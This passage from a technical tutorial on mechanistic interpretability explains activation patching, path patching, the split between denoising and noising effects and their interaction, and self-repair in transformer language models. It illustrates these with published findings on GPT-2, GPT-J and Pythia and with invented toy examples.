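Plain patching of f0's output gives a drop of 10, of which 2 is direct and 8 goes through f1. Plain patching of f1 gives a drop of 9. A sublayer profile would therefore show the two blocks as nearly equally important, although most of f0's effect depends on f1. The four drops in the table add up to 16 rather than 12 because f1 is not linear.

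The number of routes doubles with each block. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, which gives about 17 million routes at a single position, before counting separate heads or movement between positions. Researchers therefore test groups of routes or work backwards from the output one step at a time.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced one head's output with its value from a sentence with random names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through other heads, so later heads couldn't compensate for it. They found the three name movers and the two negative name movers this way. Next, they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found the four S-inhibition heads. A plain profile can't show that these heads act mainly through the name movers.

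Some papers count routes that pass through MLPs as direct, so an effect they call direct may still depend on a later MLP. Readers comparing direct effects between papers have to check which blocks each paper allowed to respond to the intervention.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching to test a complete hypothesis about which routes matter. They give all the other routes an input from an unrelated text and measure how much the output changes:

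```
proportion explained = 1 − (change when the other routes are replaced) / (change when all routes under study are replaced)
```

They applied this to induction, the ability to continue a repeated phrase. Given "I missed you so bad I missed you so", their two-layer model predicts "bad". In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses that mark to find what followed "so" earlier. The routes in this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the effect of the two induction heads.

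Three rounds of changes to the hypothesis raised the proportion to 73.5%. The revised hypothesis allowed other first-layer heads to contribute, took up to three recent tokens into account, and let one of the induction heads repeat earlier words regardless of what came before them. A profile could have identified both layers correctly even though the accepted explanation of how they work together missed most of the effect.

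The list of routes can be incomplete even when the proportion is high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set of routes that contains a majority explains the whole behaviour, so the other components look unimportant.

### Freezing the MLPs during factual recall

Meng and colleagues used sublayer profiles and a form of path patching to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When they restored ten layers at once, the effect at the last subject token peaked at 6.6 percentage points for MLPs and only 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. This is consistent with MLPs looking up the fact at the subject and attention copying it later.

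As the six-layer example showed, large MLP effects don't establish how the MLPs' outputs relate to the residual stream's peak at layer 15. To test this relationship, Meng and colleagues repeated the residual-stream experiment, restoring the clean vector at the last subject token after some layer, but kept the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The restored vector could then affect the answer only by routes that avoid those MLPs.

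The six-layer model would give these curves at S:

| Patch after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Later MLPs at S frozen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Later attention at S frozen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After layer 0 or 1, the restored vector identifies the subject but doesn't yet contain the fact. If the layer 2 MLP is frozen, it can't use that vector to add the right fact to the stream. After layer 2, the vector already contains the fact, so freezing later MLPs makes no difference. The gap between the first two rows therefore closes at the layer where the lookup happens. If the lookup happened at T instead, freezing the MLPs at S wouldn't change the curve.

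In GPT-2 XL, states in the lowest layers lost their effect when the MLPs were frozen, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention at the same token produced no such transition. The plain residual curve could not show this difference, because an MLP can't change that curve at its own position. The result is good evidence that the model needs middle-layer MLPs to turn an early representation of the subject into one that leads to the answer.

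This result is weaker evidence that these MLPs retrieve the fact. They might finish recognising the name, with retrieval happening in a later step. The frozen MLPs also still add the outputs they computed for a garbled name, which could outweigh a restored vector rather than just fail to help it. This is less likely to be the full explanation because some effects remain in higher layers, but a patch in a low layer has more frozen MLPs after it and so could be affected more.

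The pattern is an average, and some facts don't follow it. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the state at the last subject token has only a weak effect, and no other subject token has a strong one.

### Early attention in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues found that attention in the first layers had a more noticeable effect at the last subject token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention might play a larger part in storing facts in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, or that it might have to gather the tokens of a name within one or two layers because these models have fewer layers.

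In a follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested the role of this early attention in GPT-J on 501 facts. They again found a strong attention effect in the earliest layers. They then restored single states at the last subject token while freezing either the attention blocks or the MLPs at that token. Freezing attention did not shift the curve, but freezing the MLPs opened a large gap from the unfrozen curve, which shrank after layer 8. They concluded that the early attention probably helps the model recognise the name, and that attention at this token is not an important mediator of recall.

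The comparison between MLP and attention blocks is not entirely even. An MLP reads only the patched position, so freezing it removes the patch's entire effect through that MLP. Attention also reads the earlier tokens of the name, which stay corrupted whether or not the researcher freezes anything.

In the "Space Needle" example from the previous section, a patch at "Needle" has no effect until attention in layer 1 has brought in "Space", and it has its full effect right after. Freezing attention at "Needle" changes neither result, even though the model needs that attention to recognise the building.

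The result in GPT-J is therefore good evidence that, once the last subject token holds the full name, the model needs little further attention there to recall the fact. It can't show that the early attention is unimportant. Meng and colleagues don't claim that it is, since in their account attention must assemble the name before the MLPs can use it.

### Two attention layers, one of them functional

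Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) could check a localisation more fully in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* because their models are tiny. They trained 45 transformers, each with two layers, one attention head per layer and 4,051 parameters. The training data were groups of three symbols in random order, one standing for a cause and the other two for its effects. Each effect matched the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. After seeing one or both effects, a well-trained model should infer how likely each value of the cause is.

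For the patching experiment, they used pairs of sequences whose final groups differed only in the last symbol that the model had read. They moved an attention output at that symbol from one run to the other and measured how far the logits moved towards those of the other run:

```
recovery = ⟨patched − base, donor − base⟩ / ⟨donor − base, donor − base⟩
```

Here "base" is the logit vector from the run that receives the activation, "donor" is the logit vector from the run that supplies it, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. This measure uses the whole vocabulary, unlike a logit difference between two chosen answers.

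In every model, one attention layer recovered a large part of the difference and the other recovered almost nothing. This layer was the first in 31 models and the second in 14. An average profile over all 45 models would therefore have shown an effect in both layers, although no model used both.

An attention layer with a near-zero effect on its own might still matter in combination with the other, so Mohammadpour and Franke patched both together. This recovered no more of the difference than patching the functional layer alone. Patching the skip connection, which carries the current symbol past the attention block, recovered 0.469 of the difference. They report that the skip connection and the functional layer together account for the entire difference, which leaves no large effect to attribute to the other layer.

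The attention patterns supported the same conclusion. In each model, the functional layer concentrated its attention on particular positions, while the other layer spread it widely. The result also held when the activation came from a sequence with an unrelated history. These results together support a localisation much more strongly than a single peak does, although such a complete check is far easier in a model with two attention heads than in one with hundreds.

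Even here, the functional layer does only part of the computation. Its attention pattern depends on position, not on which symbols appear, and it mainly combines the symbols in roughly equal proportions. The combined vector encodes which value of the cause the evidence favours, but not how strong the evidence is. When both effects point to the same value, most of the added confidence comes from the final layer normalisation, which scales the vector up. A profile of attention and MLP outputs doesn't include that step.

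## Interaction between layers, and why restoring and corrupting give different curves

A researcher can test a layer by restoring it in the corrupted run (denoising) or by corrupting it in the clean run (noising). The two tests can give different curves because a layer's effect depends on what the rest of the model computes. One curve can peak at a layer where the other is zero. The curves would be the same if each layer added a fixed amount to the output.

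### The decomposition

Let Y(x, z) be the output measure when the model reads prompt x but the chosen activation has the value it takes on prompt z, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. The ordinary runs are Y(1, 1) and Y(0, 0). Denoising produces Y(0, 1), and noising produces Y(1, 0). Vaidyanathan and colleagues use these four values to split the total effect into three parts:

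```
pure indirect effect   PIE = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)
pure direct effect     PDE = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)
interaction            INT = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) − Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)

total effect           TE  = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = PIE + PDE + INT
```

Adding the three definitions proves this. The Y(0,1) and Y(1,0) terms cancel, and Y(0,0) appears twice with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, which leaves Y(1,1) − Y(0,0).

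The pure indirect effect is what denoising measures. Noising measures something else:

```
noising effect = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) = PIE + INT
```

Suppose the logit difference is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. Restoring a layer in the corrupted run raises it to −3, and corrupting the same layer in the clean run lowers it to 1. The denoising effect is 3, the noising effect is 5, and the interaction is the difference between them, 2. The pure direct effect is 1 − (−6) = 7, and 3 + 7 + 2 gives the total effect of 12. A positive interaction means the layer matters more when the rest of the model is in its clean state.

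The names are confusing because "natural indirect effect" can refer to either test:

| Formula | Test | Pearl's name | Name in Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | Denoising | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect |
| Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | Noising | Minus the natural indirect effect of going from 1 to 0 | Natural indirect effect |
| Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | Noised run against corrupted run | Natural direct effect | Pure direct effect |

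It is safest to identify a paper's method by which run receives the patch, rather than by the method's name. Meng and colleagues use denoising to map factual recall, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance.

The "pure" denoising effect still depends on context, because it measures the layer's effect while everything else is corrupted. If a researcher swaps the labels "clean" and "corrupted" but keeps the same output measure, the old noising effect becomes the new denoising effect with the opposite sign.

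### The bypass around every block

Interaction can arise at any block because the skip connection carries the residual stream z around it. After an MLP, the next layer receives z + MLP(z). When the MLP's output is patched, z keeps its value from the run being patched. Later layers compute a nonlinear function of the sum, so the effect of the patch can depend on z.

The bypass of an attention head also includes the other heads in its layer. In models such as Pythia, where attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, it includes that layer's MLP as well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising measures the effect through the chosen component while the bypass stays at its corrupted value. In noising, the bypass stays at its clean value.

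### Two layers that share a task

Two invented cases show how far the curves can diverge. Suppose the answer depends on layers 10 and 20, each of which supplies a signal of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and neither of which reads the other's signal. In one model, either signal is enough for the right answer. In the other, the answer needs both. The output is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the researcher patches layer 10:

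| | Either layer suffices | Both layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, Y(1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 10 restored, Y(0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 10 corrupted, Y(1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, Y(0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising effect | 1 | 0 |
| Noising effect | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | 1 | 0 |

The results for layer 20 are the same. In the model where either layer suffices, the denoising curve has spikes at layers 10 and 20 and the noising curve is flat at zero, while in the model where both layers are necessary, the two curves are swapped. Averaging the curves would hide this difference, because the average is 0.5 at both layers in both models.

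Heimersheim and Nanda use similar gates to argue that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They associate AND gates with components that depend on one another, such as a head that requires the output of an earlier head, and OR gates with parallel components, such as backup heads.

They also describe a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but leaves a random word in place of "Peace". A denoising profile would therefore show no effect at layer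 0, although the circuit can't work without the head there.

The interaction in this example comes from the choice of prompts. If the corrupted prompt changes only "Nobel" and leaves "Peace" in place, restoring the head gives the neuron the right combination, and the head scores 1 in both tests. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such narrow changes for exploration. In their experience, denoising tends to miss components and noising tends to pick up too many, and a narrow change reduces both problems.

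### Causes that one-at-a-time tests miss

Philosophers have long discussed overdetermination, in which either of two causes would be enough to produce an effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would have shattered without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so removing one rock at a time suggests that neither was a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the philosophers' work to neural networks.

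Mueller describes a possible case in which two neurons each push a third close to the top of an S-shaped response curve. When both are active, the third neuron's output is barely higher than with one alone, so removing either one changes little. Neither neuron would then appear to matter in a noising search.

In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers hadn't. Mueller counts backup heads as examples because they take over when a researcher removes another head. Removing one component at a time can reveal the active cause, but only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. The backup itself shows up only after the active cause is gone, so this method misses it.

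Mueller agrees with Heimersheim and Nanda that researchers should test in both directions, and proposes counting a component as a cause if removing it harms the behaviour or inserting it produces the behaviour. Under this rule, both layers count as causes in each of the two models above, but the rule misses all three layers in a model that decides by majority vote among them. Restoring one layer gives only one vote, which is too few for a majority, and corrupting one leaves two votes, which is still a majority. Both curves are therefore at zero for all three layers, and so is the interaction term, although the three layers together determine the answer. Finding them requires patching two or more layers at once.

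It isn't clear how often this happens. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when one effect has several causes, they usually add up, so each has a visible effect of its own. Researchers had found backup behaviour, but it usually compensates only partly.

Mueller also warns that dependence may not carry over from one step of a chain to the next. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Treating the boulder as the input and ducking as the mediator gives these effects on survival:

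```
PIE = 0    (ducking when there is no boulder changes nothing)
PDE = −1   (a boulder without ducking is fatal)
INT = 1    (ducking helps only when there is a boulder)
TE  = 0 − 1 + 1 = 0
```

The same can happen in a model when a change in the prompt creates a problem that a later layer corrects. The output doesn't change, so a researcher who selects prompt pairs by total effect would discard this pair, even though noising would reveal the correcting layer.

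### Weak indirect effects and strong direct effects

Some papers treat the direct and indirect effects as if they always added up to the total. For example, *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) states in an appendix that "a weak IE implies a strong DE", and takes this to mean that the mediator has no strong causal role. Whether this is right depends on the direction of the patch.

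The paper puts activations from an altered prompt into the run on the normal prompt, which is noising. Since the noising effect already contains the interaction, the following holds exactly:

```
TE = noising effect + PDE
```

If the noising effect is close to zero and the total effect is not, the pure direct effect must be large, so the first half of the claim is correct for noising. The second half is incorrect because a layer that shares its task with another layer has a noising effect of 0 and a pure direct effect of 1, even if it can restore the whole behaviour on its own.

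When the answer needs both layers, the denoising effect and the pure direct effect are both 0 while the total effect is 1, so the whole effect is interaction. The same is true in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and recovers only with both medicines.

This has little bearing on the main findings of *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, because they rest on strong effects. The paper studies how Gemma-2-27B answers puzzles that require an unstated country, such as naming Ottawa after a prompt that ends with the Canadian city of Oshawa. In one set of puzzles, patching a pair of heads in layer 24 with activations from a prompt about another country moved that country's answer into the model's top ten at least 73% of the time, from a typical rank in the hundreds or thousands. The patch clearly changed which country the model used,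 but other heads that redundantly do the same work could have scored low in this test.

### Rankings of heads in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in the indirect object identification task, where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted version has three unrelated names, and patched each of the model's 144 attention heads in both directions. These are some of the average effects, in units of logit difference:

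| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
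| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 (L9H9 in the paper) has by far the largest denoising effect, but corrupting it hurts performance only about a ninth as much as restoring it helps. Noising alone would suggest that head 9.6 slightly harms performance, although it is one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. The three largest denoising effects are in layers 9 and 10, while the four largest noising effects are earlier, in layers 5, 7 and 8.

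The corrupted prompts explain much of the difference. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, they contain no repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition have nothing to detect. They also contain neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring head 8.6 can direct the name movers' attention, but they can't copy a name that isn't in the prompt, so the logit difference hardly changes. Restoring head 9.9 inserts the name itself, which changes the logit difference immediately.

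The name movers have small noising effects for several reasons. One involves head 10.7, which normally lowers the logit of the right name. Corrupting this head raised the logit difference by 1.25 when the name movers were intact, but lowered it by 0.27 after all three had been corrupted. Corrupting the name movers therefore also removes some of the effect that opposes them, so the logit difference falls less than it otherwise would.

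### Backup heads and interactions between pairs

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by knocking out the name movers together and looking for other heads whose effect then exceeded a threshold. They labelled eight heads as backups, although only four behaved like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that all four have a negative interaction. These heads rank between 4 and 12 under denoising and between 15 and 128 under noising.

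A negative interaction might suggest that a head stands in for the name movers, in which case it should matter more once they are gone. To test this, the researchers measured the cross-interaction, which is the extra loss from corrupting two components together:

```
cross-interaction = (effect of corrupting both) − (effect of A alone) − (effect of B alone)
```

For three of the four heads, the cross-interaction with the name movers had a magnitude of at most 0.02, so their effects were about the same with the name movers removed. Head 10.2, which attends equally to both names and isn't one of the four, behaved more like a true backup. Its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. A single component's interaction term shows that its effect depends on something else in the model, but doesn't identify what.

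The sign of an interaction is also ambiguous. The heads that detect repetition and the negative name movers all interact positively with the S-inhibition heads, but for different reasons. The repetition-detecting heads supply information that the S-inhibition heads need, so they become less useful when an S-inhibition head is corrupted. The same corruption makes the negative name movers less harmful, because the harm they do depends on the S-inhibition heads.

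Interactions between large groups of heads can reverse the sign of an effect. Corrupting all the heads outside the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. As a result, on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, corrupting every head did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone.

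### Curvature and the distance between prompts

To see what determines the size of the interaction, let z′ be the residual stream in the corrupted run and Ψ the function that turns the stream into the output measure. Restoring the component moves the stream by δM, and restoring everything on the bypass moves it by δB. The two tests then compare:

```
denoising effect = Ψ(z′ + δM) − Ψ(z′)
noising effect   = Ψ(z′ + δB + δM) − Ψ(z′ + δB)
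```

Both take the same step δM, but from different starting points. They differ only if moving by δB changes how the output responds to δM, which is a matter of the curvature of Ψ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth Ψ:

```
INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB
|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · (largest curvature between the four runs)
```

H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unaffected, or if their effects on the output add up.

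Close prompts help because the bound contains a product of two distances, whereas the effects themselves often shrink in proportion to one. Suppose the output is m times b, where m comes from the component and b from the bypass. Both are 2 in the corrupted run and 2 + d in the clean run:

| d | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction | Interaction as a share of the noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
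| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 9% |

The bound limits the absolute size of the interaction but not its share of the effect. For example, if m and b are both 0 in the corrupted run, the denoising effect is 0 and the noising effect consists entirely of interaction, no matter how small d is.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings from the two tests on five combinations of task and corruption, using three small models. A rank correlation of 1 means that both tests put the attention heads in the same order:

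| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word from singular to plural | 0.99 |
| Indirect objects | The names trade places | 0.92 |
| Gender bias | The profession word | 0.83 |
| Larger year in "from 1745 to 17" | The first year's last two digits become 01 | 0.52 |
| Indirect objects | All names replaced by others | 0.51 |

The order roughly fits the theory, but the number of changed words doesn't reliably predict how much the rankings disagree. In the year task, the prompts differ in only two digits, yet the rankings disagree almost as much as when the researchers replaced every name. The bound depends on how far the activations move and how sharply the later layers respond, and a reader can't judge either from the prompts.

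The agreement between rankings when the names are swapped may have another cause. Suppose a dataset uses each pair of prompts in both directions and always measures the right answer minus the wrong one. Noising in one direction is then the same experiment as denoising in the other, so the average noising and denoising effects must be equal, even if the interaction is large on every pair. In the data with swapped names, the summed interactions averaged close to zero but varied more between prompts than the pure effects did, as would happen if interactions of opposite sign cancelled. A researcher can check for this by plotting the interaction for individual pairs.

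The gender bias result also concerns an older assumption that there is no interaction. Vig and colleagues found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model. Both effects start from the original prompt, so any gap between their sum and the total is the interaction. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Vig and colleagues used the small gap to justify the assumption. The theory suggests that the gap was small because "nurse" and "man" make a close pair of prompts, so the assumption needs checking for each new set of prompts. It also doesn't cover interactions among mediators, which were large for the neurons in the same study.

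Models that researchers build as test cases may also be misleading, because a method that works well on them may do worse on trained models. Tracr, for example, compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the model's mechanism. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found very little interaction in these compiled models and attribute this to their piecewise linear computation. Piecewise linearity can't be the whole reason, since max(0, m + b − 1) is piecewise linear but equals 1 only if both inputs are 1. The four runs also have to fall within the same linear piece.

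### Interactions created by the output measure

Since Ψ ends with the output measure, changing the measure changes the interaction. Suppose a component and its bypass each add 2 to the difference between two logits, whatever the other does, and the model chooses only between those two answers. The interaction in logit difference is zero. In probability, it depends on the starting point:

| Logit difference in the corrupted run | Denoising effect on probability | Noising effect on probability | Interaction |
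|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.28 |

Both parts of the same additive model appear necessary in the first row, but either one appears nearly sufficient in the last. Before taking an interaction as evidence that layers work together or are redundant, a researcher should check that it also appears in logit difference.

### From single heads to whole layers

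The rankings above are for attention heads, whereas a per-layer profile usually patches an entire attention block, MLP or residual stream. The same algebra applies to these larger patches, but the size of the interaction differs. We can't estimate it by scaling up the results for heads, because a larger patch also leaves less of the model on the bypass.

Patching the residual stream at every position leaves no bypass, so both tests give the total effect and the interaction is exactly zero at every layer. When only one position is patched, the other positions act as the bypass. If that position is the last token, the interaction is zero before any differing information reaches it and after the final layer.

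The two curves can differ in between. In the earlier "Space Needle" example, the position of "Needle" receives "Space" in layer 1 and passes the fact on in layer 4. Patching the stream there in both directions gives:

| Patch after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising effect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

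Restoring "Needle" after layer 0 isn't enough to recover the answer without "Space", but corrupting "Needle" is enough to break it. So only the denoising curve rises at layer 1. When a rise at the subject appears under denoising but not under noising, the model is probably still combining the tokens of the name.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give some evidence about whole MLP layers from the year task in GPT-2 small. They replaced the outputs of early MLPs with averages over prompts whose year ends in 01. Knocking out MLP 1 lowered the output measure by 0.374 and knocking out MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but knocking out both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so a noising profile understates their effects. MLP 0 showed the opposite pattern with each of the next three MLPs. Knocking out MLP 0 and MLP 1 together lowered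 the measure by 0.286 less than the sum of their separate effects, as expected if the later MLP depends on the output of the earlier one.

These figures describe pairs of layers, not the gap between the noising and denoising curves at a single layer. Experiments that knock out one layer and measure how later ones compensate are also relevant. Computing both curves is the direct way to measure the interaction for a particular profile.

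### Reporting the interaction

The denoising effect doesn't contain the interaction, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against using it alone, based on evidence from the indirect object task. Nine of the circuit's 26 heads detect repeated names or supply information for doing so. Ranking heads by noising effect puts all nine in the top 26, while ranking by denoising effect puts only one of them, head 5.5, that high.

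Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interaction but can also remove the effect of interest. When the names only swap positions, the two rankings nearly agree, but noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second under noising when all the names change. These heads drop out because they contribute almost entirely through the interaction, which the more similar prompts suppress.

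Controlling for every interaction with certainty requires testing all combinations of components, which is infeasible for 144 heads. Even the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL have about 280 trillion combinations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose reporting the interaction as a separate result, as epidemiologists do when the effect of one exposure depends on another. In their view, a large interaction term is a sign that the conclusion depends on the prompts and that ranking components one at a time may miss some of the mechanism.

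There is a strong case for reporting the interaction in per-layer profiles, because measuring it takes little extra compute. A researcher who has a denoising curve for 48 layers needs only 48 more patched runs per prompt to get the noising curve, and can then plot the difference between the two. Where a layer's interaction is large, testing pairs of layers can help identify which others it interacts with. GPT-2 XL has 1,128 such pairs, few enough to patch exactly on a modest set of prompts.

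A layer's function is harder to infer from the interaction. In the indirect object task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues could compare the signs with roles that Wang and colleagues had already established, but even then the same sign corresponded to different relationships. They caution that the heads in this circuit fall into unusually distinct groups, and that where a function is spread over many components, the interaction terms would mix several relationships. The denoising effect also varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than its mean for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, so a plot of the interaction needs to show the spread as well as the average.

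## Redundant layers and self-repair

A layer can contribute a lot to the model's prediction on a prompt and still have a measured effect close to zero when a researcher corrupts its output. Later layers read the residual stream, so their outputs change when the layer's contribution is gone, and this change can partly compensate for the loss. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are one example of this self-repair.

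The table gives invented numbers for how much each block adds to the logit of the right answer before and after a researcher corrupts the attention output in layer 18.

| Block | Clean run | Layer 18 attention corrupted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 18 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention in layer 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| Late MLPs | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| All other blocks | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
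| Logit of the right answer | 13.5 | 12.9 | −0.6 |

The noising profile shows an effect of 0.6 at layer 18. If attention in layer 12 adds 0.8 and nothing compensates for its loss, the profile peaks at layer 12, even though layer 18 adds two and a half times as much in a normal run.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured such changes in a 32-layer language model of the Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts and looked at the logit of the model's top answer. For each attention and MLP block at the last token, they computed two quantities:

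```
direct effect = what the block's output adds to the logit, with the final normalisation held fixed
total effect  = logit after replacing the block's output − logit in the clean run
```

The paper's "total effect" is the effect of replacing one block's output, not the difference between a clean and a corrupted run. Apart from its sign, it is a noising effect. The replacement outputs came from 15 other prompts.

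McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of replacing a block was smaller than its direct effect on most prompts and in most layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because replacing a block removes its contribution and also deprives later blocks of that input. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

To find out why, they replaced the output of one block and remeasured the direct effects of all the later blocks. When they replaced attention in layer 18 on one prompt, attention in layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The late MLPs, which lower the logit of the top answer in a normal run, lowered it less after the replacement.

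Across all prompts, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect of each attention layer with the summed response of the later blocks. The two were most closely related at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. In the layers with the strongest response, later blocks restored about 70% of the lost logit. The repair came mostly from attention in earlier layers and almost entirely from MLPs by layer 23.

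Self-repair can change the shape of a noising profile as well as its height, because the last layers have few blocks after them to compensate. If repair removes 70% of one layer's effect and none of another's, two layers that contribute equally will have measured effects that differ by a factor of more than three.

### Erasure and replacement

A small noising effect can have two quite different causes, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a small model. Let u be the input, let x be a layer's output, which normally equals u, and let the final output be y = x + f(x, u), where f is a later layer:

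```
erasure:      f = −x                          so y = 0 whatever x is
self-repair:  f = 0 if x = u, otherwise u     so y = u in the clean run and after x is set to 0
```

Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. Erasure keeps the layer's contribution from ever reaching the output. In self-repair, the layer produces the whole output in a normal run, and another layer produces it when x is set to 0.

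A denoising experiment can distinguish erasure from self-repair. Suppose u is 0 in the corrupted run, and the researcher restores only x. The output stays at 0 under erasure but rises to the clean value of u under self-repair. Partial erasure is harder to detect. If a later layer always cancels 70% of x, the noising and denoising effects are both 0.3x, so comparing the two curves reveals no interaction even though the later layer has removed most of x.

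### Repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. Their measure is:

```
self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. When every head in Pythia-1B was tested on a million tokens, the model partly compensated for the removal of many of them. The same effect appeared in other models, mostly in the later layers.

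Repair was much less regular on individual tokens than on average. For the same head, the model sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, in which case removing the head raised the logit. Some heads with substantial direct effects showed no clear relationship between the size of their contribution and the loss from removing them. A correction such as multiplying each point of a noising curve by a fixed factor would therefore be unreliable, particularly for single prompts.

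Some of the repair doesn't come from any layer. Before the model computes its logits, the final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S falls to S′ and the normalisation enlarges everything that remains. If no later block responds, the change is:

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)
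```

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Redundant layers can't explain this part of the repair, which comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

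They also found that small sets of neurons in the last MLP account for much of the remaining self-repair. These neurons oppose the head's contribution in the clean run and oppose it less after the head is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about searches for important components. Importance is so unevenly distributed that a head can lose a large fraction of its measured effect and still stand out. This loss is a greater problem for components near the threshold and for the exact order of points on a curve.

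In the indirect object task, removing the three name movers triggers repair, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers. These heads have less to suppress without the name movers. The paper finds that the backup heads use a different mechanism.

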